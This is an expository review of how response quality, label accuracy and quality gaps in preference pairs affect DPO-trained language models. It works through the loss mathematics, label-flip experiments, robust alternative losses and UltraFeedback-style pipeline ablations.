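# Response Quality and Label Accuracy in Preference Data for Language Models

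## What can be good or bad about a preference pair?

Preference data is training material for language models, made up of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response is better. The response marked as better is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Developers use these pairs late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate given answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Comparisons became popular partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

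A developer who wants better preference data can pay for better responses, from stronger models or more skilled writers, or for more accurate labels, from more careful annotators. Studies disagree about which improves the trained model more. The two are hard to compare partly because changing the responses tends to change the labels, and vice versa.

### Making a pair

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks the better one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), most popular public datasets now use a strong language model instead of a person. Here, "annotator" means whoever or whatever supplies the scores or labels, which can be a person, a language model, or a reward model (a model that gives a response a numerical score).

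The typical pipeline is the one used for UltraFeedback, a dataset by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023). They collected prompts, had four models answer each one, and had GPT-4 score the answers. The four answers to a prompt form the candidate pool, which a further rule has to reduce to two responses. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, took the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They preferred a random response to the lowest-scoring one because it gave more variety and made the training task harder. The rule is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the same selection.

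The scores determine which response counts as better and also which of the four responses enter the training set.

### Training on a pair

The common training methods rest on a model of where labels come from, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(g), \qquad g = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

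where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at $z=0$. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten to both leaves the probability where it was.

The older way to use the pairs is to train a reward model first. Developers give a copy of the SFT model an output layer that produces a single number, then train it to minimize $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ averaged over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with weight $\beta$ keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data. At this stage the language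 model learns from its own responses, and the original pairs influence it only through the reward model's scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the model that best trades reward against the penalty has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

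where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Write $h(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\pi(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much likelier the response is under $\pi$ than under the starting model. Solving for the reward then gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,h(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward constant $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. Substituting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

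$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the same log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, in place of $\pi$. The first log-ratio is positive if training has made the chosen response more likely than it was at the start, and negative if less likely. The second is the same measure for the rejected response. Their difference times $\beta$ is the margin $u$. The logistic function turns $u$ into the probability that the model, treated as a reward model, assigns to the label. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. With a smaller $\beta$, the model must move further from its starting point to reach a given margin.

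Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value Tunstall and colleagues used. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so $u$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training multiplies the probability of the chosen response by $e^5$ (about 148) and divides that of the rejected response by the same factor, $u$ rises to 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. If the label were reversed, the same model would have a loss of 1.31 on this pair.

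The formula doesn't measure how good either response is. It treats a pair of excellent answers the same way as a pair of terrible ones, and Lambert points out that DPO gives every pair equal weight, however much better the chosen response is. The margin can also grow while both responses become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster. Lambert describes this as a core issue with the method. So DPO may not make the model more likely to write an excellent chosen response, whereas the objective of SFT is to raise the probability of the given answer.

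A wrong label swaps $y_c$ and $y_r$, which reverses the direction of the update. The size of the update is proportional to $\sigma(-u)$, which is large when the model ranks the pair in the opposite order to the label. If the model already ranks two responses correctly with a margin of 1, the update has a weight of 0.27 under a correct label and 0.73 under a wrong one.

### Quality, accuracy and gap

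Three properties of preference data need separate names. Response quality is how good a single response is by a stated measure, regardless of the response it is paired with. Label accuracy is the share of pairs whose label agrees with the standard treated as correct. The quality gap is the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, which some papers call the delta or the margin.

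Label accuracy depends partly on response quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a correct label (one that favours the response with the higher hidden score) is the logistic function of the gap between the two responses' hidden scores. A gap of 0.2 gives about 55%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A team that swaps its rejected responses for much worse ones will therefore get more accurate labels from the same annotator with the same instructions. If it instead improves the rejected responses until they are almost as good as the chosen ones, the labels become less accurate, although the average response is better.

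The gap also affects the strength of the training signal. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, write the DPO loss as an average over the two possible labels, weighted by the probability $p$ that the annotator prefers one response. Differentiating this average shows that the expected push towards that response is proportional to $p - \sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the margin. At the start of training $\sigma(u)$ is one half, so $p - \sigma(u)$ is 0.38 for a pair with a gap of 2 and 0.05 for a pair with a gap of 0.2. The push stops when $u$ equals the gap. But a real dataset usually has one label per pair, so this result holds at best on average over many similar pairs, and a model can overfit to individual labels.

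Data from human annotators show the same dependence on the gap. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, annotators marked how much better their chosen response was, and Meta measured how often a reward model for helpfulness predicted their choice. The model predicted it for 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. A mismatch can come from an error by either the model or the annotator. But Meta also found that annotators agreed with one another more often when the responses were clearly different, which suggests that the labels, too, are less reliable when the responses are similar.

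Measured label accuracy also depends on the standard used to check the labels. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs as win, tie or loss and compared their judgments with GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 33%. The students agreed with one another on 54.7% to 58.1% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote of the three students 68.6% of the time. The same GPT-4 labels are therefore wrong about 40% of the time when checked against individual students and about 31% of the time when checked against the majority vote, and no single student would have been a more dependable standard than GPT-4.

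Kim and colleagues argue that this kind of uncertainty differs in kind from uncertainty about the responses. Developers control how prompts and responses are produced, and can cover them better by collecting more data. Human preferences stay noisy because people are subjective and inconsistent and change their minds. The argument is plausible for vague goals like theirs ("prioritize older individuals", in a maternal health programme). It is probably too strong for ordinary chat data, because the jump from 59.7% to 68.6% suggests that a vote among just three people removes a fair amount of individual noise.

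Writers on data quality do not always consider these properties together. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) divides data quality into heterogeneity (annotators with different tastes), distinguishability (the gap in quality between the two responses) and noise (wrong labels). It has no separate heading for the absolute quality of the responses.

### One pool, three annotators

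For example, a prompt might have four responses whose true quality is 9, 7, 5 and 3 on a ten-point scale. The pipeline pairs the annotator's favorite response with their least favorite.

| Annotator | Chosen | Rejected | Label | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: ranks all four correctly | 9 | 3 | correct | 6 |
| Careless: overlooks the merits of the 9 | 7 | 3 | correct | 4 |
| Mistaken: puts the 3 above the 9 | 3 | 9 | wrong | −6 |

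(These are points on a rating scale. A gap of 6 here is not a gap of 6 in the Bradley-Terry model, whose units depend on how reliably annotators tell responses apart.)

The careless annotator's label is correct, since 7 is better than 3, so label accuracy for this pair is as high as the careful annotator's. But the best response is missing from the data, and the gap between the two responses is a third smaller. A researcher who looked only at the finished pairs would attribute this to poorer responses.

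Selecting the rejected response at random, as *Zephyr* does, makes labelling problems harder to separate from response problems. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the annotator gives the best one a 6 but scores the others correctly. The 7 becomes the chosen response, and the rejected response is drawn at random from the other three. One time in three, the true 9 is drawn and the pair has a wrong label. Two times in three, the 5 or the 3 is drawn, and the pair has a correct label but a worse chosen response. A measure of label accuracy would therefore detect the scoring error only a third of the time.

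### Separating the factors

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AIR* that earlier work fails to separate the components of preference data, so a gain credited to better annotation may come from better responses or more varied prompts. They address this by varying one component while holding the others fixed. Researchers have three ways of doing this for responses and labels, but each allows another factor to affect the result.

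The cleanest way to test the effect of label errors is to leave every response in place and reverse some of the labels. The share reversed is called the flip rate. Because the texts stay the same, any loss of performance comes from the labels. Reversing a label also changes which response counts as chosen, so the average quality of the chosen responses drops. If every pair has one response rated 9 and one rated 3, a flip rate of 20% lowers that average from 9 to 7.8. Random flips also differ from the errors of real annotators. They are equally likely for pairs with wide and narrow quality gaps, while under the Bradley-Terry model most errors occur in pairs with narrow gaps. A 20% flip rate therefore reverses many obvious cases that hardly any annotator would get wrong.

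Researchers can also keep the responses and change the annotator, which gives realistic errors. What this tests depends on whether they fix each pair or only the pool of responses from which pairs are built. In one of their experiments, He and colleagues had two annotators score the same four responses to each prompt, then built pairs from each set of scores. The pairs could therefore contain different responses, as with the careful and the careless annotator above. This is a fair test of which annotator to use in such a pipeline. To measure the effect of label accuracy alone, researchers would have to fix both responses in each pair and let the annotators decide only which is better.

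The remaining design keeps the annotator fixed and changes the responses. The gap is the quality of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so improving the chosen response must also change either the rejected response or the gap. With the pool of 9, 7, 5 and 3, comparing training on 9 against 7 with training on 5 against 3 changes the average quality while keeping the gap at 2. Comparing training on 9 against 3 with training on 7 against 5 changes the gap while keeping the average at 6. Studies of "better chosen responses" usually replace 7 against 3 with 9 against 3, which changes both the average and the gap. The annotator's error rate will then change too, unless the labels come from a more reliable source, such as the known correct answer to a mathematics problem.

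### Scoring the trained model

All these experiments end by training a model and measuring how good it is, often with AlpacaEval 2. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers to each instruction and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model compared with itself would score 50%.

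The raw win rate favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues asked the baseline model to be either concise or detailed, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. This length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same prompts, and its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous answers, was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the raw win rate. The correction needs some long and some short answers from each model to estimate the effect of length, but AlpacaEval does not check for them. *Anchored Preference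 Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) mentions this as a possible cause of error in some of its results.

Other studies report an average over several benchmarks. He et al. used six, covering chat, instruction-following, mathematics, coding and reasoning, and averaged the scores on a 100-point scale. Such an average depends less on any one test, but it can hide where a gain comes from. In one of their comparisons, which used five of the benchmarks, DPO raised the average from 34.0 to 43.5. The ArenaHard score rose by 20 points and the LiveBench score by about 2. About 90% of the total gain came from ArenaHard, WildBench and MT-Bench, which all use a language model as judge.

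Judges also have biases. Lambert lists biases toward length and toward text resembling the judge's own output, and Cui and colleagues add sensitivity to the order of the answers. The choice of judge can shift a result considerably. When Cui and colleagues had the same 266 comparisons judged by people, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, their trained model's average win rate was 64.3% according to people, 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 76.1% according to Claude 3 Sonnet. A bias is harder to spot when the labeler and the judge share it. If GPT-4 labels the training pairs and a GPT-4 model judges the result, a bias common to both will count as accuracy in the labels and as quality in the trained model, whether or not any reader shares it.

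## How much do wrong labels hurt the trained model?

Experiments that reverse some labels at random have found very different amounts of harm to the trained model. In one experiment, reversing 30% of the labels lowered the win rate of a DPO-trained model by less than four points, while in another, reversing 40% lowered it by more than twenty. Some of this difference is probably due to the labels' original accuracy, and some to DPO, which gives the most weight to the labels that the model fits worst.

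### What random flips do to the signal

Suppose annotators prefer response $y_1$ with probability $p$, and an experimenter then reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$. A label in the altered data favours $y_1$ with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

The first form adds the probabilities of two cases, one in which the label favoured $y_1$ and was kept, and one in which it favoured the other response and the experimenter reversed it. The second form shows that flipping multiplies the distance between $p$ and one half by $1-2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $\tilde p$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so the better response still gets most of the labels.

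Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, proved that a model which fits the flipped labels as well as DPO allows will reproduce $\tilde p$. Its margin $u$ is then the log-odds of $\tilde p$, that is, $\log\big(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)\big)$. For a clear preference ($p = 0.9$) and a weak one ($p = 0.6$), the numbers are:

| Flip rate | $\tilde p$ if $p=0.9$ | Fitted margin | $\tilde p$ if $p=0.6$ | Fitted margin |
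|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, simulated a single pair of responses in which one was always better. Under the ordinary loss, the fitted probability that this response was better settled near 0.8 when 20% of the labels were flipped and near 0.6 when 40% were.

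A smaller margin keeps the model closer to its starting point, as does a larger $\beta$. In the formula for the best model, the reward appears only as $r/\beta$, so shrinking every reward by 40% has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.17. For weak preferences, a 20% flip rate shrinks the log-odds by almost exactly 40%. With unlimited data, a developer could largely undo the damage by lowering $\beta$.

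Real datasets are finite, so flipped labels do harm that no setting of $\beta$ can repair. They shrink the signal but leave the random scatter of the labels as large as before. Averaging $n$ labels reduces the scatter only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the number of labels needed to detect a weak preference grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. A 20% flip rate multiplies that number by 2.8, a 40% rate by 25 and a 45% rate by 100. The harm should therefore grow slowly at first and then very fast as the flip rate nears one half.

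### An experiment with a known standard

An early study by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found this pattern. They trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarize Reddit posts, using the TL;DR dataset, and to reply helpfully in a conversation, using part of Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue (HH). For each prompt, the SFT model wrote eight responses, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs.

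A separate model with 11 billion parameters served as the standard of truth. Its scores determined which response in a pair was better, and later whether the trained model's answers beat those of the SFT model. This is artificial, since no real annotator or reader is involved. But it avoids a problem that affects most later studies, because at a flip rate of zero every label is correct by the standard used in the final test.

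Below a flip rate of 30%, each ten-point increase in the flip rate lowered the win rate by less than ten percentage points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the SFT model more than half the time at a flip rate of 45%, but less than half the time when the labels were completely random. Each result comes from five to ten training runs with different random seeds.

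The formula predicts that training on random labels will leave a model unchanged. But a finite set of random labels still pushes the model in some direction, and a random change is more likely to harm than improve a model that already writes sensible text.

Liang and colleagues cite this study for the claim that ten more points of noise may cut DPO's win rate by 30 points, but that is true only when label accuracy is close to chance. Going by these curves, raising label accuracy from 80% to 90% would add fewer than ten points to the win rate, while a ten-point improvement from 55% would add much more.

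Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage with stronger regularization, which is meant to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. They raised $\beta$ in some runs and the dropout rate, the share of the network randomly switched off at each training step, in others. Raising $\beta$ generally did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate, while raising dropout lowered it considerably.

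### Flips in larger models

Reversed labels did little harm to DPO in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). The study trained Google's PaLM 2-XS on about 60,000 pairs of plans for everyday goals, such as going to see a film. In each pair, a person wrote one plan and the larger PaLM 2-L wrote the other. An instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L labeled the pairs and, in the final test, judged the trained model's plans against PaLM 2-L's.

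DPO raised the win rate from 47.7% for the SFT model to 83.2%. With 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels reversed, it reached 83.0%, 81.5% and 79.6%. Even at 30%, DPO kept about 90% of its gain. The test had 861 goals, so the drop at 10% amounts to one fewer winning plan. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

Liang and colleagues tested two seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and found mostly larger losses. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered scores by between 4 and 8 points on two dialogue datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison. On TL;DR, it lowered Mistral's score by 13.4 points and Llama's by 21.6. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on the dialogue datasets, and with the dataset's chosen summaries on TL;DR. Mistral's UltraFeedback score without flipped labels,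 90.6%, comes from the published *Zephyr* model, so the drop to 86.2% at a 20% flip rate may partly reflect differences in training.

Wang and colleagues used smaller but newer models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, and had GPT-5 compare their answers with those of the SFT model. A 20% flip rate lowered scores by 5 to 9 points, and a 40% rate lowered them by 16 to 19. In all four combinations of model and dataset, scores fell more between 20% and 40% than between zero and 20%, which fits the steepening curve. The results of Liang and colleagues fit it less well, because in four of their six combinations the first 20 percentage points of flips lowered scores more than the next 20.

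In the last experiment, *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the labels mark the safer response. DPO on the original labels raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4.1 mini, slightly, from the SFT model's 41.1% to 44.2%. With 30% of the labels flipped, the win rate was 41.8%, so about three quarters of the gain was lost. According to one automatic safety judge, DPO on the original labels also lowered the share of test prompts that drew an unsafe answer from 71.3% to 57.1%. With 30% of the labels flipped, the share was 69.1%, so most of that reduction was lost too.

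| Study | Model | Data | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* | PaLM 2-XS | Everyday plans | 83.2 | 81.5 | 79.6 | – |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 86.2 | – | 82.7 |
| | Mistral-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 | 68.3 | – | 65.8 |
| | Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 63.0 | 56.8 | – | 49.6 |
| | Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 56.2 | – | 54.0 |
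| | Llama-2-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 | 46.1 | – | 44.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | TL;DR | 56.8 | 42.4 | – | 35.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | HH | 85.4 | 80.4 | – | 69.8 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | 72.2 | 64.6 | – | 56.1 |
| | Qwen-3-1.7B | HH | 75.4 | 68.2 | – | 58.2 |
| | Qwen-3-1.7B | TL;DR | 73.9 | 65.4 | – | 54.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 44.2 | 43.2 | 41.8 | – |

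(Win rates of plain DPO in percent, by flip rate. The opponents and judges differ between studies, so only the changes along a row are comparable.)

### Why the losses differ

Randomly flipping 20% of the labels in a dataset that already contains errors leaves more than 20% of them wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that HH and TL;DR already contain errors. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, a 20% flip rate corrects some of them but brings the total to 35%. A 40% flip rate brings it to 45%, which is in the steep part of the curve that Gao and colleagues found. In the experiment on everyday plans, the model that supplied the labels also judged the result. By that judge's standard there were almost no errors at the start, so a 30% flip rate meant about 30% wrong labels. This could explain much of the difference between that study and the ones that used human labels.

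The everyday plans may also be unusually easy to learn from. Every pair compared a human plan with one by PaLM 2-L, so the two probably differed in similar ways from pair to pair. If a model needs to learn only a few general differences, it can learn them from tens of thousands of labels even when many are wrong. Another test in the same study gives some support to this, because what the DPO-trained model had learned about telling human plans from PaLM 2-L's worked much less well on other pairs. The model picked the better plan in 94.0% of new human and PaLM 2-L pairs, but in only 61.6% of pairs comparing PaLM 2-L with GPT-4 and 66.3% of those comparing it with GPT-3.5.

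Repeated training on the same pairs can make flipped labels more harmful, because a large model may start to memorize individual labels. Liang and colleagues measured win rates on TL;DR after each epoch (one complete pass through the data). With the original labels, a second epoch raised Llama's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. With 20% of the labels flipped, Llama's win rate fell from 42.4% after one epoch to 39.2% after three, and Mistral's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. Studies that stop training early, or pick the best of several saved versions of the model, will therefore find less harm from flipped labels. The study of everyday plans picked the best of four saved versions.

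Points of win rate are a poor unit for comparing studies. The Pythia experiment and the 20% flip rate on everyday plans both show a drop of about two points, but Pythia had gained only three points from DPO, while PaLM 2-XS had gained 35. The results of Wang and colleagues are easier to put on a common scale because the opponent is the SFT model, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. Measured from 50%, between 64% and 86% of DPO's advantage remained at a 20% flip rate, and between 19% and 56% remained at a 40% rate. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is 60% at the lower rate and 20% at the higher.

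### How much of the damage belongs to DPO

DPO weights each pair's update by $\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the model's margin under the pair's label, so a mislabelled pair gets the most weight after the model has learned the correct ranking from other pairs. If the margin under the wrong label is −5, the weight is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

Liu and colleagues tracked how strongly each pair contributed to the updates while Pythia trained for three epochs. A minority of pairs accounted for a growing share of the updates, while the model's accuracy in ranking unseen pairs stopped improving or fell. Those pairs may have been mislabelled, but a correct label on a difficult pair also produces a large loss.

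Wang and colleagues derived a loss that reduces this effect. If labels flip with probability $\eta$, the model should expect to see a given label with probability $(1-\eta)\,\sigma(u) + \eta\,\sigma(-u)$. Their loss, UDPO, is the negative logarithm of this probability, apart from a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\frac{e^{u}+a}{e^{u}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 0$ this is the ordinary DPO loss. With $\eta = 0.2$, a pair with a margin of −5 gets a weight of 0.02, down from 0.99 under ordinary DPO. The loss treats a label that contradicts a firmly learned ranking as probably flipped, so the label has almost no influence.

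They compared UDPO with several existing alternatives. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed margin, so there is no reward for pushing the two responses ever further apart. The rDPO loss corrects for an assumed flip rate, and Dr.DPO limits the influence of outlying pairs. With Llama-3.2-3B, the win rates at flip rates of zero and 40% were:

| Loss | HH, 0% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 40% |
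|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 56.1 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 77.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 77.2 |

Every row uses the same responses and the same reversed labels, but flipping 40% of the labels lowers the win rate on TL;DR by 16 points with DPO and 4 with Dr.DPO. Most of the useful information must have survived the flips, and plain DPO failed to extract it. The smaller Qwen model benefited less from the alternatives to DPO. Its win rate on TL;DR still fell by 13 points with UDPO and 12 with Dr.DPO, compared with 19 with DPO.

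Label smoothing, the simplest remedy, does little to help. It assumes each label has a fixed probability of being wrong and averages the DPO loss over both possible labels. On average, this has the same effect as reversing more labels at random, so it moves the fitted margins further towards zero when flipped labels have already made them too small. Wang and colleagues found that its average win rate was slightly below plain DPO's for both models.

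The alternatives also outperform DPO when no label flips are added. On TL;DR, UDPO then beats DPO by 14 points. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that their method corrects errors already in the dataset, and Liang and colleagues conclude the same from a 16-point advantage for their method, ROPO. Another explanation is that plain DPO increases margins too much even when the labels are right. IPO doesn't model label errors, yet it has the same 14-point advantage over DPO. If label errors were the main reason for the difference, it should grow as errors become more common, but *CompassDPO*, which limits the influence of pairs with high losses, has a win rate 15.7 points above DPO's without added flips and 13.3 points above it with 30%.

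ROPO changes the responses as well as the loss. It discards the pairs with the highest losses, has the model write new responses to the same prompts, and adds some of these as rejected responses, with one of the original responses as chosen. Its comparison with DPO is therefore not about labels alone. Liang and colleagues did test the parts of the method separately for Mistral on UltraFeedback. With only the part of the loss designed to tolerate noise, and no filtering or new responses, the win rate fell from 89.2% to 86.3% at a 40% flip rate, while DPO's fell from 90.6% to 82.7%. Adding filtering raised the win rate at 40% flips to 88.1%, and also adding new responses gave 87.7%. On this dataset, the robustness came from the loss and the filtering, and new responses helped only when the labels were fairly clean.

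Flip experiments with plain DPO therefore overstate how much accurate labels matter to a developer who can choose another loss. They are still a fair guide for the many pipelines that use plain DPO.

### Errors that are not random

Real annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Gao and colleagues simulated this with two kinds of annotator. The first preferred a response with probability $\sigma(\text{gap}/\gamma)$, where the gap is that response's true score minus the other's, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the choice more random. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. On TL;DR, the error rate was 20% with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 40% with $\gamma = 3.9$. The second added a random error to each response's score and then picked the higher one, much like an imperfect reward model.

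At the same error rate, the three kinds of error lowered the win rate by similar amounts. One would expect errors that fall mainly on close pairs to do less harm than random flips, because getting a near-tie wrong loses little. The reason they did not may be that most of the pairs were close, so random flips would also have fallen mainly on close pairs. In more than half of the pairs, the true scores differed by less than about 1.4, which corresponds to 80% confidence in the better response.

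The kind of error did matter for filtering. Gao and colleagues removed every pair whose true scores gave less than 80% confidence. This improved the trained model when errors were concentrated in close pairs, even though it discarded over half the data. It didn't help when the flips were random, because the share of wrong labels stayed the same among the remaining pairs.

Filtering left pairs with wider quality gaps and removed the same amount of data under both kinds of error, but it helped only where it also made the labels more accurate. In this experiment, the benefit seems to have come from accuracy, and wider gaps alone were not enough to make up for the lost data. A developer couldn't copy the method exactly, since the filter used the true scores. Very strict filtering, at 99% confidence, left too little data and made the model worse under every kind of error.

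Errors that favour a particular kind of response are more dangerous than any of these. Suppose an annotator overrates long answers and mislabels 60% of the pairs in which the longer response is worse, but makes no other mistakes. If those pairs are a third of the data, the overall error rate is 20%, the same as in a mild flip experiment. But within those pairs, a response that should win 90% of the time wins only 42% of the labels, and its fitted log-odds fall from 2.20 to −0.32. The signal has reversed, so more data from the same annotator would reinforce the model's wrong preference.

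Wang and colleagues' proposed correction can handle error rates that vary from pair to pair, but only if every rate is below one half. In this example, it would fail on exactly the pairs that need correcting. An evaluation would also miss the problem if the judge shared the annotator's preference for longer responses. Random flips are therefore a poor guide to the harm from a biased annotator, even at the same overall error rate.

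### How many real labels are wrong?

Papers on robust training often state that 20% to 40% of real preference labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both give this range and cite Gao and colleagues, who collected the figures from earlier work. The rates were 19% to 37% for human annotators on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models. For language models, they were 22% on TL;DR and about 28% to 30% on Anthropic's dialogue data. For reward models, they were 21% to 27% on TL;DR and about 36% on Meta's data for helpfulness and safety.

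These figures count disagreements between annotators, or between a model and human labels, and they don't show which side was wrong. The disputed pairs also include many in which neither response is clearly better, like those that Meta's annotators marked as "negligibly better" or unsure.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* used PaLM 2-L to rate the original response pairs in TL;DR and Anthropic's helpfulness data. The model's confidence clustered in two ranges, above 95% and between 50% and 55%. A second annotator would contradict a large share of the labels in the lower range. If the two responses are equally good, flipping the label doesn't change the expected training signal, because $\tilde p$ is one half at any flip rate. Such a label adds variance to the signal but does not favour a worse response.

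The same study compares people and a model more directly. PaLM 2-L and human judges each chose between a plan by PaLM 2-L and one by GPT-3.5 for 861 goals, and they agreed on 81.3% of them. In 77 of the 161 disagreements, the model preferred PaLM 2-L's plan and the people preferred GPT-3.5's. In the other 84, the preferences were reversed. PaLM 2-L therefore showed no sign of favouring its own plans, although a nearly even split cannot rule out other shared or opposing biases. A developer who counted all 161 disagreements as labelling errors would get an error rate of 19%, without knowing how many were the model's mistakes, the people's mistakes or close calls.

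## What do ablations of UltraFeedback-style pipelines find?

Developers run ablations to find out which step of their pipeline is worth improving. They change one step, such as the annotator or the pool of models that write the responses, and retrain the model on the resulting data. Several of the most detailed ablations of preference data use UltraFeedback or a pipeline modelled on it. Replacing one strong annotator with another has little effect in these experiments, but their results differ on how much the quality of the responses matters.

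### From prompts to pairs

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,000 each came from the synthetic datasets UltraChat and Evol-Instruct. FLAN supplied standard language tasks, and TruthfulQA and FalseQA supplied questions that can lead a model to repeat a misconception or accept a false premise.

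Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. It included several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that similar styles would appear in both good and bad answers. Otherwise, a model trained on the data could learn to prefer a style that happened to go with quality. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle to follow, which made the answers more varied.

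GPT-4 then scored the answers in two ways. It rated all four answers to a prompt together, giving each a score from 1 to 5, with reasons, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also took each answer separately, wrote a critique and gave a single overall score.

The overall scores were less reliable than the aspect scores. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of score, added the same other datasets to both, and tested them on four sets of human preferences. The model trained with aspect scores had an average accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 69.9% for the one trained with overall scores. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, later found hundreds of answers that had the maximum overall score of 10 but a highly negative critique. Zephyr's training data used the overall scores, so these bad answers had become chosen responses.

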